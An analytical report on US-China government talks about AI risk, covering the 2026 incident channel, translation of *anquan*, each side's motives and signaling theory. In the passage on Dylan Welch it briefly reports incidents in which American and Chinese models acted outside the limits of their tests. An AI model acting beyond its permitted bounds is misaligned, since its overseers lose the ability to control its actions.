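# How official commitment affects US-China talks on AI safety

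## What the US-China AI talks are and how they began

The US-China AI talks are meetings between US and Chinese officials about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The first took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, and the second in September 2026, under President Donald Trump. That month the two governments also announced a formal dialogue on AI risks and an incident channel, a direct line for telling each other about serious AI incidents. They have not signed a binding agreement on AI.

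### What such talks can produce

An official dialogue is a series of meetings in which government representatives compare positions on an agreed subject. It does not have to produce a deal, which makes it easier to start than a negotiation and easier to let lapse.

At a minimum, official talks can produce shared wording that both governments publish under their own names. In Lima in November 2024, for example, both published the view that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This did not oblige either government to show how its forces comply.

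The two governments give up more when they exchange information. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on the site ChinaTechNews. The former US officials in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) valued the talks partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that argument too, which gives them a reason to limit what they share.

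A communication channel is more durable than either. It needs people on each side whose job is to answer, a way to reach them, and some understanding of when to call.

The September 2026 outcome falls well short of a binding agreement, which would oblige each government under international law. The two governments announced the dialogue and the channel in separate statements, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) observes that the leaders finished their Washington talks without a formal agreement on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments went a little further for their armed forces, agreeing to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications.

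### Who talks, and on whose authority

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, and Track 2 talks are between unofficial experts. Track 1.5 talks include both, and the officials often attend in a private capacity. Experts at Track 2 talks can speak more freely than officials, but they cannot make commitments on anyone else's behalf. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026), published on the eve of the Washington summit, describes an informal network of Track 2 dialogues on AI at think tanks and universities.

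Officials in Track 1 need a mandate, an instruction from a leader that allows them to negotiate on a subject. Without one, they can do little more than restate existing policy. The mandate for the current talks dates from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two heads of state had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

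The talks take place behind closed doors, so most of the public evidence comes from official statements, including the readout, or account of the meeting, that each government usually publishes afterward. The two sides' versions seldom match exactly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), another ChinaTechNews report, quotes both governments' texts from September. The White House wrote that the next exchange would be "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote "in November 2026". The White House also used the term super intelligence (SI), the Trump administration's official name for AI, which does not imply AI beyond human ability. The State Council continued to write "AI", although the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term SI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

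Much of the agenda concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that the September round, then being planned, was expected to be about the risks of these models.

Building such models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and China's access to those chips is the main technology dispute between the two countries. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai expected AI talks to focus more on that dispute because trade negotiators on both sides had taken over coordinating them. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the Americans proposed the system in New York in September and that the proposal did not include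 chip controls.

### The risks on the agenda

The two governments' interests are closest on the risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists. According to a text from Tsinghua University in Beijing, capable AI could help small groups, or even individuals, do biological work that once required an advanced state laboratory. Neither country gains from that. Xi Jinping told Trump in September that the two sides could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

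Accidents are harms that nobody intended. Loss of control is more serious, and means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot readily stop it. The two governments describe the need for human control in similar language. Xi said in the same talks that AI must stay under human control, and Bessent spoke in November of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". These general statements don't specify which decisions a human has to make or how anyone would check.

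Military use covers AI in weapons, target selection and the command of nuclear forces. It was the focus of the Geneva meeting, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Each side also has the most to lose by being open in this area, because any limit on AI in warfare would restrict its own forces.

In a real incident, these categories could be hard to tell apart. The Tsinghua text warns that two governments with little trust in each other could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If a criminal group or a malfunctioning AI system disrupted a power grid, for example, the affected government would have to decide quickly whether the other state was responsible, and an incident channel would let it ask that state.

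### Safety, security and the word *anquan*

Specialists writing in English usually use "AI safety" to mean preventing unintended harm, and "AI security" to mean protecting against people who intend harm, such as hackers, thieves and hostile states. Chinese has one everyday word for both, *anquan* (安全), which appears in the terms for national security, cybersecurity and workplace safety. Translators therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security" when the word appears next to "AI". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) uses both words for the same remarks by Xi in Shenzhen, with "safety" in the headline and "AI security risks" in the line beneath it.

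The choice of translation affects what an American reader thinks China is offering. "Cooperation on AI safety" suggests researchers comparing ways to test models, while "cooperation on AI security" could suggest talks between defence or intelligence agencies, or a complaint about chip controls, which Washington justifies on national security grounds. *Anquan* can also cover risks that US officials would call neither safety nor security. China's 2024 technical standard on *anquan* requirements for generative AI services, whose title has been translated both ways, includes content that violates "core socialist values" among its risks.

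The confusion also runs in the other direction. When an American official says the talks will cover safety but not national security, the distinction is clear in English. It is less clear in Chinese, where the same word means both "safety" and "security."

Negotiators can work around this. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Chinese texts use *anquan* for nuclear safety and *anbao* for nuclear security. Officials can also name the harm they have in mind instead of using the abstract noun. The September 2026 statements come close to that, though the drafters may not have been thinking of translation. Both governments wrote of "risks and benefits" and of "incidents" in the passages that set up the dialogue and the channel. The phrase "AI safety channel" comes from American headlines.

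### Timeline

- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Biden and Xi agree to open government talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: officials hold the first round.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi endorse human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 14 and 15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to a new dialogue between their governments on AI.
- 20 September 2026, New York: Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng meet, and the US side proposes an alert system.
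- 23 to 25 September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi agree to the dialogue and the incident channel.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi meet for the third time in the year.
- Mid-December 2026, Miami: Trump and Xi plan to meet again, at the Group of 20 summit.

Chinese writers often call the Woodside meeting the San Francisco summit, after the nearest large city.

Six of these eight entries are leaders' meetings at which AI was one of many topics. The Beijing summit also dealt with trade and Taiwan, and Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) counted few major new deals from it. Even the New York meeting covered trade as well as AI, and eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) describes the participants as economic officials preparing for the summit. Only the Geneva meeting was devoted to AI alone, and it and the New York meeting were 28 months apart.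 The governments scheduled another round for November 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed it as due on 17 November.

### What counts as progress

Leaders and officials tend to call any meeting productive, so a useful definition of progress has to rest on things an outsider can observe. Four steps meet that standard:

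1. A meeting held: both governments confirm that their officials met on the subject.
2. A text agreed: both publish wording that matches in substance.
3. A mechanism built: it has staff, a procedure and a working connection.
4. A mechanism used: one side sends a message, or both run a test, and the other side responds.

The talks in Geneva reached the first step, and those in Lima reached the second. The incident channel reached the second step in Washington, but two months later there was still no evidence that it had reached the third. EconoTimes found no public statement, as of 17 November, of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled such details in private, in which case this measure understates what they have done.

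The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi set up after their May summit, is a helpful comparison. The White House announced in September that the board had begun to operate. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that it first met by video on 13 November, according to China's Commerce Ministry. The board had therefore reached the fourth step within six months. The AI channel had less time, since the leaders agreed to it only in September, but the subject probably matters too. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to begin with something easy.

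An emergency line may go unused for a year because no serious incident occurred, so a test message counts as use for the fourth step. The four steps do not measure safety itself, since two governments could complete all of them and still handle a real incident badly.

Official commitment means a government's stated intention to cooperate, together with the staff, time and concessions it puts behind it. In the first round, commitment seems to have come before progress. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to hold talks, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. The order is less clear for the incident channel. Bessent proposed this alert system four days before Trump and Xi met at the White House. Stanciuc reported that, as of 21 September, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. It had accepted by 26 September. The summit may have pushed Chinese officials to decide, or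 the leaders may have endorsed something their officials had nearly finished.

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that with the two of them in charge the countries were "never going to have a problem". *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that he vowed the same day to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Leaders can be on warm terms while very little work is done on the AI channel. This leaves open whether official commitment produces progress, follows from it, or substitutes for it.

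## Why each government takes part

In interviews and readouts, officials in Washington and Beijing tend to give reasons for the AI talks that flatter their own side. A better way to judge a motive is to compare what the government did with what that motive would lead it to do. Almost any motive would bring officials to a first meeting, so a government's proposals, its choice of delegates and the topics it refuses to discuss are better evidence than its attendance.

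### Washington's motives

In Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "nonstate actors" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). A government that wants to reduce shared risks this way should ask for talks on narrow technical subjects, send people who understand them, and accept that American help may make China's models safer.

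The evidence fits the first two predictions fairly well. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Washington brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, by the time of the Beijing summit, the two sides were considering a short agenda of model failures, uncontrolled autonomous weapons and attacks using openly published models.

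American willingness to make Chinese models safer is harder to judge. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Bessent's remarks in May did not go as far as the views of Sheehan or Singer, who both work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Trump's interest in safety also has a clear limit. Before the September summit he wrote that he would discuss AI with Xi but wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank.

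The former US officials who defended the talks in July 2026 did so for intelligence reasons as well as safety. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, described dialogue as "self-preservation from a national security standpoint" at an Asia Society event in San Francisco. Chow reports that she also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". By this argument, the talks serve US security even if they never lead to an agreement.

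A government that joined the talks to learn would want to meet often and would ask more questions than it answered. This is hard to check because the talks are private, and Chu was not speaking for the Trump administration. But Washington does have something to learn, because many Americans in the field suspect that China is secretly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, while its officials talk about factories and practical applications. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times report, quotes Sheehan describing this suspicion as the idea of "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere".

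Of all the American motives, the wish to prevent a misread incident best matches what Washington did. A government with that motive would probably ask for a line of contact before it asked for rules, and Washington did so. A senior administration official told reporters just before the Beijing summit that the two countries "should establish a channel of communication", according to the same Los Angeles Times report, and Bessent proposed the notification system in September. The Americans did this despite poor experience with earlier lines. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recalls that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

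Washington also has complaints to deliver, mainly about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of someone else's. A White House memo in April 2026 accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports. That memo did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns. On 8 September three US agencies went further. They named six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and said that the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless.

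Complaining about distillation was probably not Washington's main purpose, since the subject does not seem to have dominated the meeting in New York twelve days later. Lim and Kok report that George Chen of The Asia Group listed it among the sensitive subjects that future meetings could address. Washington seems to have made the accusation in public and kept the first conversation to less contentious subjects. The two aims conflict, because Washington accuses Chinese officials of tolerating theft but wants their government to answer an emergency call.

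Finally, both governments want to keep the wider relationship calm. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, judged that both prioritized their fragile 2025 economic truce going into the Beijing summit. AI is a useful summit subject for a government with that priority because an agreement to keep talking requires little of it. Trump treated AI much this way in Shenzhen, where he named super intelligence alongside farm products and energy as areas for cooperation, according to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

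His administration had concerns besides calm, though, and did not put off new chip controls for the sake of a smooth summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 16 November, three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power.

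### Beijing's motives

Chinese advisers describe the shared danger much as Bessent does. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol in April that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," according to *MAD problem* (2026), an article in The Economist. If Beijing believes this, Chinese laboratories should be testing for extreme risks and Chinese specialists should be attending the talks.

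Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's. Chinese industry as a whole looks less careful. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluations with any release over the past year, according to a column in the Jewish World Review. Beijing also sent diplomats to Geneva when Washington sent technical experts.

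Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offers an explanation that fits both kinds of evidence. He told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, sincerely believed the two countries needed to cooperate, but that their urgency was "considerably lower than ours". He thinks their urgency has since risen. Mark Beall wrote in Townhall (2026) that many Chinese officials he met understood the mutual threat even as they complained about export controls.

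The broad meaning of *anquan* also matches a difference in the two governments' priorities. SCSP argues that the Communist Party's immediate concern is whether the spread of AI weakens its control over information and social order. On that view, a fake video of a senior leader would be a national security incident. American officials are unlikely to want a joint programme against such videos.

Recognition as an equal is a separate motive for Beijing. A government with this motive would pay close attention to the title of the dialogue, the rank of each counterpart and the wording of each text. In May 2026 Beijing suggested a formal mechanism led by Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, according to a source who spoke to Laurie Chen of Reuters. A notice for Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* calls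 both countries major AI powers, and Bessent gave Beijing similar recognition in May when he called them "the two AI superpowers".

The two governments also describe their relationship differently. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) notes that when the US government uses "constructive strategic stability", the phrase for relations that came out of the Beijing summit, it adds "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Xi's version in Shenzhen was "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The addition of "respect" has historical roots. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at Carnegie, told The Economist that the "unequal treaties" foreign powers forced on China in the 19th century have left Chinese officials wary of deals that could fix the country in second place.

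The same wariness affects who writes the rules. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say in setting international AI standards. If so, it should welcome jointly drafted texts and resist American templates. Bessent described such a template in May, when he spoke of putting "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then rolling those out to the world, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Beijing has not accepted such an arrangement. In September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower development and described a Chinese lead as a grave danger. Chinese diplomats also seek an equal say over AI standards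 in multilateral forums.

American critics think China takes part mainly to win relief from export controls. If so, Chinese officials would raise chips at any meeting on AI, offer safety promises in exchange, and lose interest when Washington refused. This is consistent with the Geneva talks, where the Chinese delegation turned quickly to export controls, according to four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times.

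Events in 2026 fit this explanation less well, because Beijing accepted the incident channel even though the American proposal left out chip controls. Beijing may have hoped to get relief another way. Lawder reports that in May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. But Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for it, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own supply. Export controls clearly matter to Beijing, but wanting them lifted cannot be its only reason for talking.

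Beijing wants a steady relationship for practical reasons. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a government with economic troubles at home that wants to extend the trade truce, gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima (2026), describes Xi's stability framework as an attempt to secure "a more predictable Trump" for the rest of his term.

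This motive makes the AI talks easy to start but vulnerable to disputes over other subjects. The Economist notes that China broke off climate talks with the United States in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. A government that values AI talks mainly for the sake of the relationship could drop them just as quickly.

### Who needed the talks more

Bessent told CNBC in May that the talks are possible because "we are in the lead," and that he doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. He may have meant that the stronger side can talk with little risk. Lawder's report on the interview instead presents the American lead as the reason Beijing wants guardrails.

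Neither reading explains the timing, because the United States also led in 2024, when the talks stalled after one round, and in 2025, when no round took place. In News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?* (2026), a copy of a New York Times report, Singer instead suggests that Washington was relaxed about including China early on, partly because it was confident of its lead. He said US policymakers fully recognised that Chinese AI could affect American security when DeepSeek released a powerful model in early 2025.

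At first, this made Washington more competitive. Interest in talks returned only in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find weaknesses in software. If Singer is right, the size of the American lead mattered less than China having come close enough to be dangerous.

The Chinese state media and columnists surveyed by Asia Times (2026) gave the opposite explanation in July 2026. They said Washington had called for the AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, wrote that Chinese models were now "going toe-to-toe" with those of Anthropic and OpenAI and that American "panic makes sense". Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, called Trump's overture a manoeuvre ahead of the November midterm elections. These are commentators' opinions and not necessarily the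 Chinese government's position.

Their account also has a problem, because Beijing had been asking for talks too. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire writes that the Chinese government had long sought such a dialogue. McGuire led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and is not sympathetic to the Chinese position. Beijing also suggested the formal mechanism in May, if Laurie Chen's source is right, and Washington proposed the alert system in September.

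Chen Xia's forecasts held up better than his explanation of motives. He expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on chips, which is close to what the Washington summit produced. He also predicted that containment would become more obvious after the midterms, and the new chip restrictions of 16 November fit that prediction. But his view that the talks were an election manoeuvre would not explain why Trump, in Shenzhen three days later, was still calling for cooperation on super intelligence after the vote was over.

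Estimates of the gap depend on the measure. McGuire put China eight months behind. The Fudan scholars cited figures from Stanford University's AI Index and a public ranking of chatbots, showing the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March. Bessent and the Global Times can therefore each cite a figure that supports their position.

### The case against talking, and the replies

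McGuire makes the most detailed argument against expecting much from China. He thinks Beijing worries far more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with powerful models, and therefore treats a safety dialogue as a way to get technology, alongside chip smuggling and distillation. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, wants Washington to approach the diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations". The Los Angeles Times report describes a pattern that worries people like him, in which Beijing says it is behind and secures a compensating advantage and larger concessions in negotiations.

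Supporters of talks take the danger of leaks seriously. Singer would bar both sides from explaining how they try to make models disclose sensitive data, and from sharing specialised biological knowledge. He also wants the US government to consult model developers before its officials say anything technical. Sheehan would end the talks if Chinese officials cared only about chips. These limits would reduce the danger but not remove it. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University points out in The Economist that data for monitoring safety is hard to distinguish from information that helps developers build better models.

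Another objection is that meetings give Beijing standing it has not earned. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that China's stated concern about AI safety is performative and serves "to make the Americans look bad". Harding, an analyst at Heritage, would judge the summits by Chinese actions rather than "optics". He can point to growing evidence he had found by September that China was not keeping its May commitments on farm purchases.

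Ding sees value in the symbolism that the critics dislike. He told the New York Times that a signal from the two leaders would show Chinese and American experts that they could cooperate on AI without political trouble. That matters because Bessent himself had attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting Chinese researchers to a public forum in Washington. If Fedasiuk is right about Beijing's purpose, an American refusal to meet would help Beijing achieve it.

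The critics also worry that talks will delay American action. Harding warns that a stable relationship would favour Beijing if it restrained Washington while Chinese pressure continued, and notes that a White House review was still holding up more than $14 billion in arms for Taiwan in September. But there is little sign that talks have held Washington back on AI. SCSP observes that neither government agreed in September to slow anything down, and the Commerce Department tightened chip access the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. McGuire recommends combining a narrow dialogue with "maximum pressure" on export controls, and American policy that week looked much like that.

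The hardest objection to answer concerns verification. McGuire expects China to refuse any limit that stops it from catching up. Even if China accepted one, he writes, the agreement would be "impossible to verify" and the country would be unlikely to keep it. Harding likewise doubts that guardrails will constrain China if nobody can check or enforce them.

Sheehan largely accepts this and sets a more modest goal for the talks. He would treat binding agreements as a bonus and aim in the meantime to learn how well the other side understands a risk, because officials who have put serious thought and effort into one can usually show it in a long conversation. He admits that understanding does not guarantee action. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes a similar case for the incident channel, which he says requires no strategic trust because it rests on "shared vulnerabilities". A government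 can check some of what it hears in an emergency call against its own evidence, which it cannot do with a promise about what happens inside a foreign laboratory.

McGuire also writes that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that China's leaders have never been through anything comparable. Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, has expectations almost as low, but in *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) he argues for building channels before the risks become harder to ignore. He points to the summer's incidents, in which American and Chinese models acted outside the limits of their tests. The Soviet example partly supports him, because Washington and Moscow could have used a hotline during the missile crisis but didn't agree on one until nine months later.

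China has sceptics too. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who supports engagement, told the New York Times that many Chinese scholars, especially in security and defence, see the safety talks as a trap to slow China's development. They point out that Trump was loosening AI rules at home while American experts urged caution on everyone else. Hawks in both countries therefore believe the same meetings will hold back their own country and help the other.

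The replies make a reasonable case for meeting, though not for a binding agreement. Despite his doubts, McGuire does not oppose a meeting confined to safety. The American experts disagree mostly about what should accompany the talks. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a split over whether a dialogue requires sustained or tighter chip controls, or looser ones.

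### Why mixed motives matter

Suppose officials from the two countries meet to compare how they test whether a model could help someone design a dangerous virus. A government that mainly wants to reduce the risk has a reason to describe its failures as well as its methods, because the other country's mistakes could start an epidemic at home. A government that mainly wants information will be just as willing to attend, send capable people, ask good questions and propose another round, but when asked about its own failed tests, it will offer only general principles.

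Some people in both countries think in the second way. Chu argues for talks partly as a way to find Chinese weaknesses, and The Economist reports that some in China fear that sharing safety data is a ruse to take their technology secrets. Officials on either side who hold such views would readily meet but guard their data.

The two governments could compromise by agreeing on common tests and keeping the results private. This would suit a cautious government that wants safer models, but also one that wants to look cooperative without giving anything away. An outsider counting meetings couldn't tell these motives apart until one side asked for a failed test result and the other had to decide whether to share it.

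## Stated support and practical urgency

Negotiators, like outsiders, have to judge the other government by what it says and does. Its statements are easy to find, but deciding how much weight to give them is harder. Political scientists have studied that problem for decades in trade, arms control and military crises.

### What a leader's promise changes

When leaders commit to talks, they give the officials below them a mandate. Once the US president has agreed with Xi to hold talks on AI, a Treasury official with an idea for an alert system can ask other departments for comments, request staff and propose the idea to the Chinese side.

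A promise can also settle an argument inside a government. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes how this happened after the Bonn economic summit of 1978. At the summit, President Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national output, and Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. The governments carried out almost everything they had promised.

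Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government had already wanted the policy but had been losing the argument at home. American negotiators even invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports. Carter's closest political aides still opposed lifting oil price controls after the summit, and he delayed the last stage until October 1981, after the next election. But both supporters and opponents agreed that the Bonn promise had been instrumental in his decision.

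Putnam described international bargaining as a two-level game. Each leader negotiates with foreign governments and also with agencies, legislators and interest groups at home, and a deal has to satisfy both. He called the range of agreements a country's domestic players would accept its "win-set", and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. The United States and China each have people who want to cooperate on AI safety and people who think the talks are a trap, so a promise by Trump or Xi gives the supporters something to cite. If Putnam is right, the same promise would achieve little in a government where nobody already wanted the policy.

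Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its promise but chooses not to, from involuntary defection, in which a leader makes a promise sincerely but cannot get others at home to go along. Involuntary defection matters for AI because private companies build the leading American models. If Trump promised Xi that the United States would promptly report dangerous test results, keeping that promise would depend on companies that take part in federal testing by choice.

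Xi has more power over Chinese companies, but Putnam's idea of domestic approval covers any agency whose help a deal requires, and China's security services could object to releasing data. Negotiators on both sides also have a reason to exaggerate such obstacles, because saying "I could never get it accepted at home" is a good way to win concessions. The other side has to guess whether the obstacle is real.

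### Tying hands and sinking costs

A promise is informative only if an insincere leader would hesitate to make it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can meet that condition. They can tie their hands by making a commitment in public, so that audiences at home will punish them for breaking it. They can also sink costs by spending money up front that they cannot recover whatever they do next, as a government does when it mobilises troops in a crisis.

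In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either type of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

Tying hands works only if people can tell that a leader has broken a promise and they object. Most promises about AI do not meet the first condition, because nobody can tell exactly when a government stopped managing AI risks. The two governments' September promise to hold another exchange by the end of November 2026 was easier to verify, since anyone could check on 1 December whether officials had met.

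It is uncertain whether the public in either country would object if its government broke a promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how Washington could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) reports that, in survey experiments with 5,375 adults in China, empty threats and commitments exposed the government to public disapproval. But Chinese citizens learn about diplomacy largely from media that the government controls, so officials can give a promise little publicity or blame the other side when it fails.

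Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more types of cost. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, fall due later no matter what the government does. Reducible costs come at the start, but the government can recover some of them through later actions. In Quek's experiments, every type of cost made a signal more credible when it was high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

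In the AI talks, an incident channel creates installment costs because someone has to staff it every night. A government that trained bilingual AI specialists for the talks would incur a reducible cost, since it would get full value from them only if the talks continued.

### How much a signal should count

The numbers in this example are invented. An American analyst initially sees a 40 percent chance that China is serious about AI safety, meaning that it would keep cooperating even when cooperation became inconvenient. Beijing then issues a friendly statement. The analyst thinks 95 percent of serious governments would make such a statement, but so would 85 percent of insincere ones.

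If 100 governments were in China's position, 40 of them serious and 60 not, then 38 of the serious ones and 51 of the others would make the statement, or 89 in all. Since 38 of those 89 are serious, the analyst's belief that China is serious should rise from 40 percent to about 43 percent.

Suppose instead that Beijing sends a minister to talks on a fixed date. The analyst thinks 70 percent of serious governments would do this and only 20 percent of insincere ones. Out of 100 governments, 40 of them serious, that means 28 serious and 12 insincere ones would send a minister. The analyst's belief that Beijing is serious should therefore rise from 40 to 70 percent.

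This calculation uses Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the starting belief, *s* the share of serious governments that would send the signal and *i* the share of insincere ones that would, the new belief is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*i*). The higher the ratio of *s* to *i*, the more the signal raises the belief. That ratio is about 1.1 for the statement and 3.5 for the minister.

| What Beijing does | Serious governments that would do it | Insincere governments that would do it | Belief if it happens | Belief if it does not |
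|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a friendly statement | 95% | 85% | 43% | 18% |
| Sends a minister on a fixed date | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |

The last column helps explain why governments keep making statements that persuade hardly anyone. Almost every government makes them, so one that didn't would look bad. In the example, silence would cut the analyst's belief by more than half.

Repeating a friendly statement adds less evidence than it might seem, because a government that has made one can make nine more without giving anything up. Ten such statements would raise the analyst's estimate from 40 to about 67 percent if each were independent evidence, which they are not.

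A minister's visit can also lose its value as evidence. If insincere governments learn that analysts trust such visits, more of them will send ministers. Once 60 percent of them do, a visit raises the analyst's belief that a government is sincere to only 44 percent, hardly more than a friendly statement does.

### What diplomatic reassurance cannot prove

Patell and Guest consider an extreme case of this copying, in which the United States is about to build AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other states and wants to convince them that it would never do so. A restrained government would accept sunk costs to look restrained, because it wants to avoid a preventive attack. An aggressive government would accept costs at least as high, because it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is ready. A rival therefore cannot tell from sunk costs which of the two it is facing.

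Two further problems make such a promise hard to believe. The first is that power shifts. A government's behaviour while other states can still punish it is weak evidence of what it would do once they no longer could. The second, which Patell and Guest call "type shift", is that a government's intentions change when its leaders do, or when the same leaders change their minds. Biden left office fourteen months after agreeing to the AI talks at Woodside, and whatever Chinese officials had learned about his intentions was a poor guide to Trump's.

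Patell and Guest describe private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk, but they still see several uses for diplomacy. Officials who stress the same goals over a long period give some evidence of their priorities, and they can point out interests that both countries share, such as using AI against disease. Their meetings also create the contacts through which governments can later negotiate more costly commitments. Because intentions can change, regular contact helps by giving each government fresh evidence of the other's intentions. It also lets a government find out whether the other side believes it.

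The AI talks require much less trust than the case in the paper, because an incident channel depends on honest accident reports, not on promises about how a government would use a lead in AI. Even in that harder case, Patell and Guest think rivals would need less reassurance if they were unsure whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage.

### A ladder of evidence

The same reasoning applies to what governments do in the AI talks. The acts below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest for an insincere government to copy.

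1. **General praise.** A leader speaks in favour of cooperation or safe AI, which costs nothing and commits nobody to a next step.
2. **A leader's mandate.** Officials may now negotiate. The leader has also taken some personal responsibility for the result.
3. **A date and a named lead.** Everyone can see if the date passes without a meeting, and one official will have to explain why.
4. **Technical staff.** The government takes scarce experts away from other work. They may also reveal what it knows.
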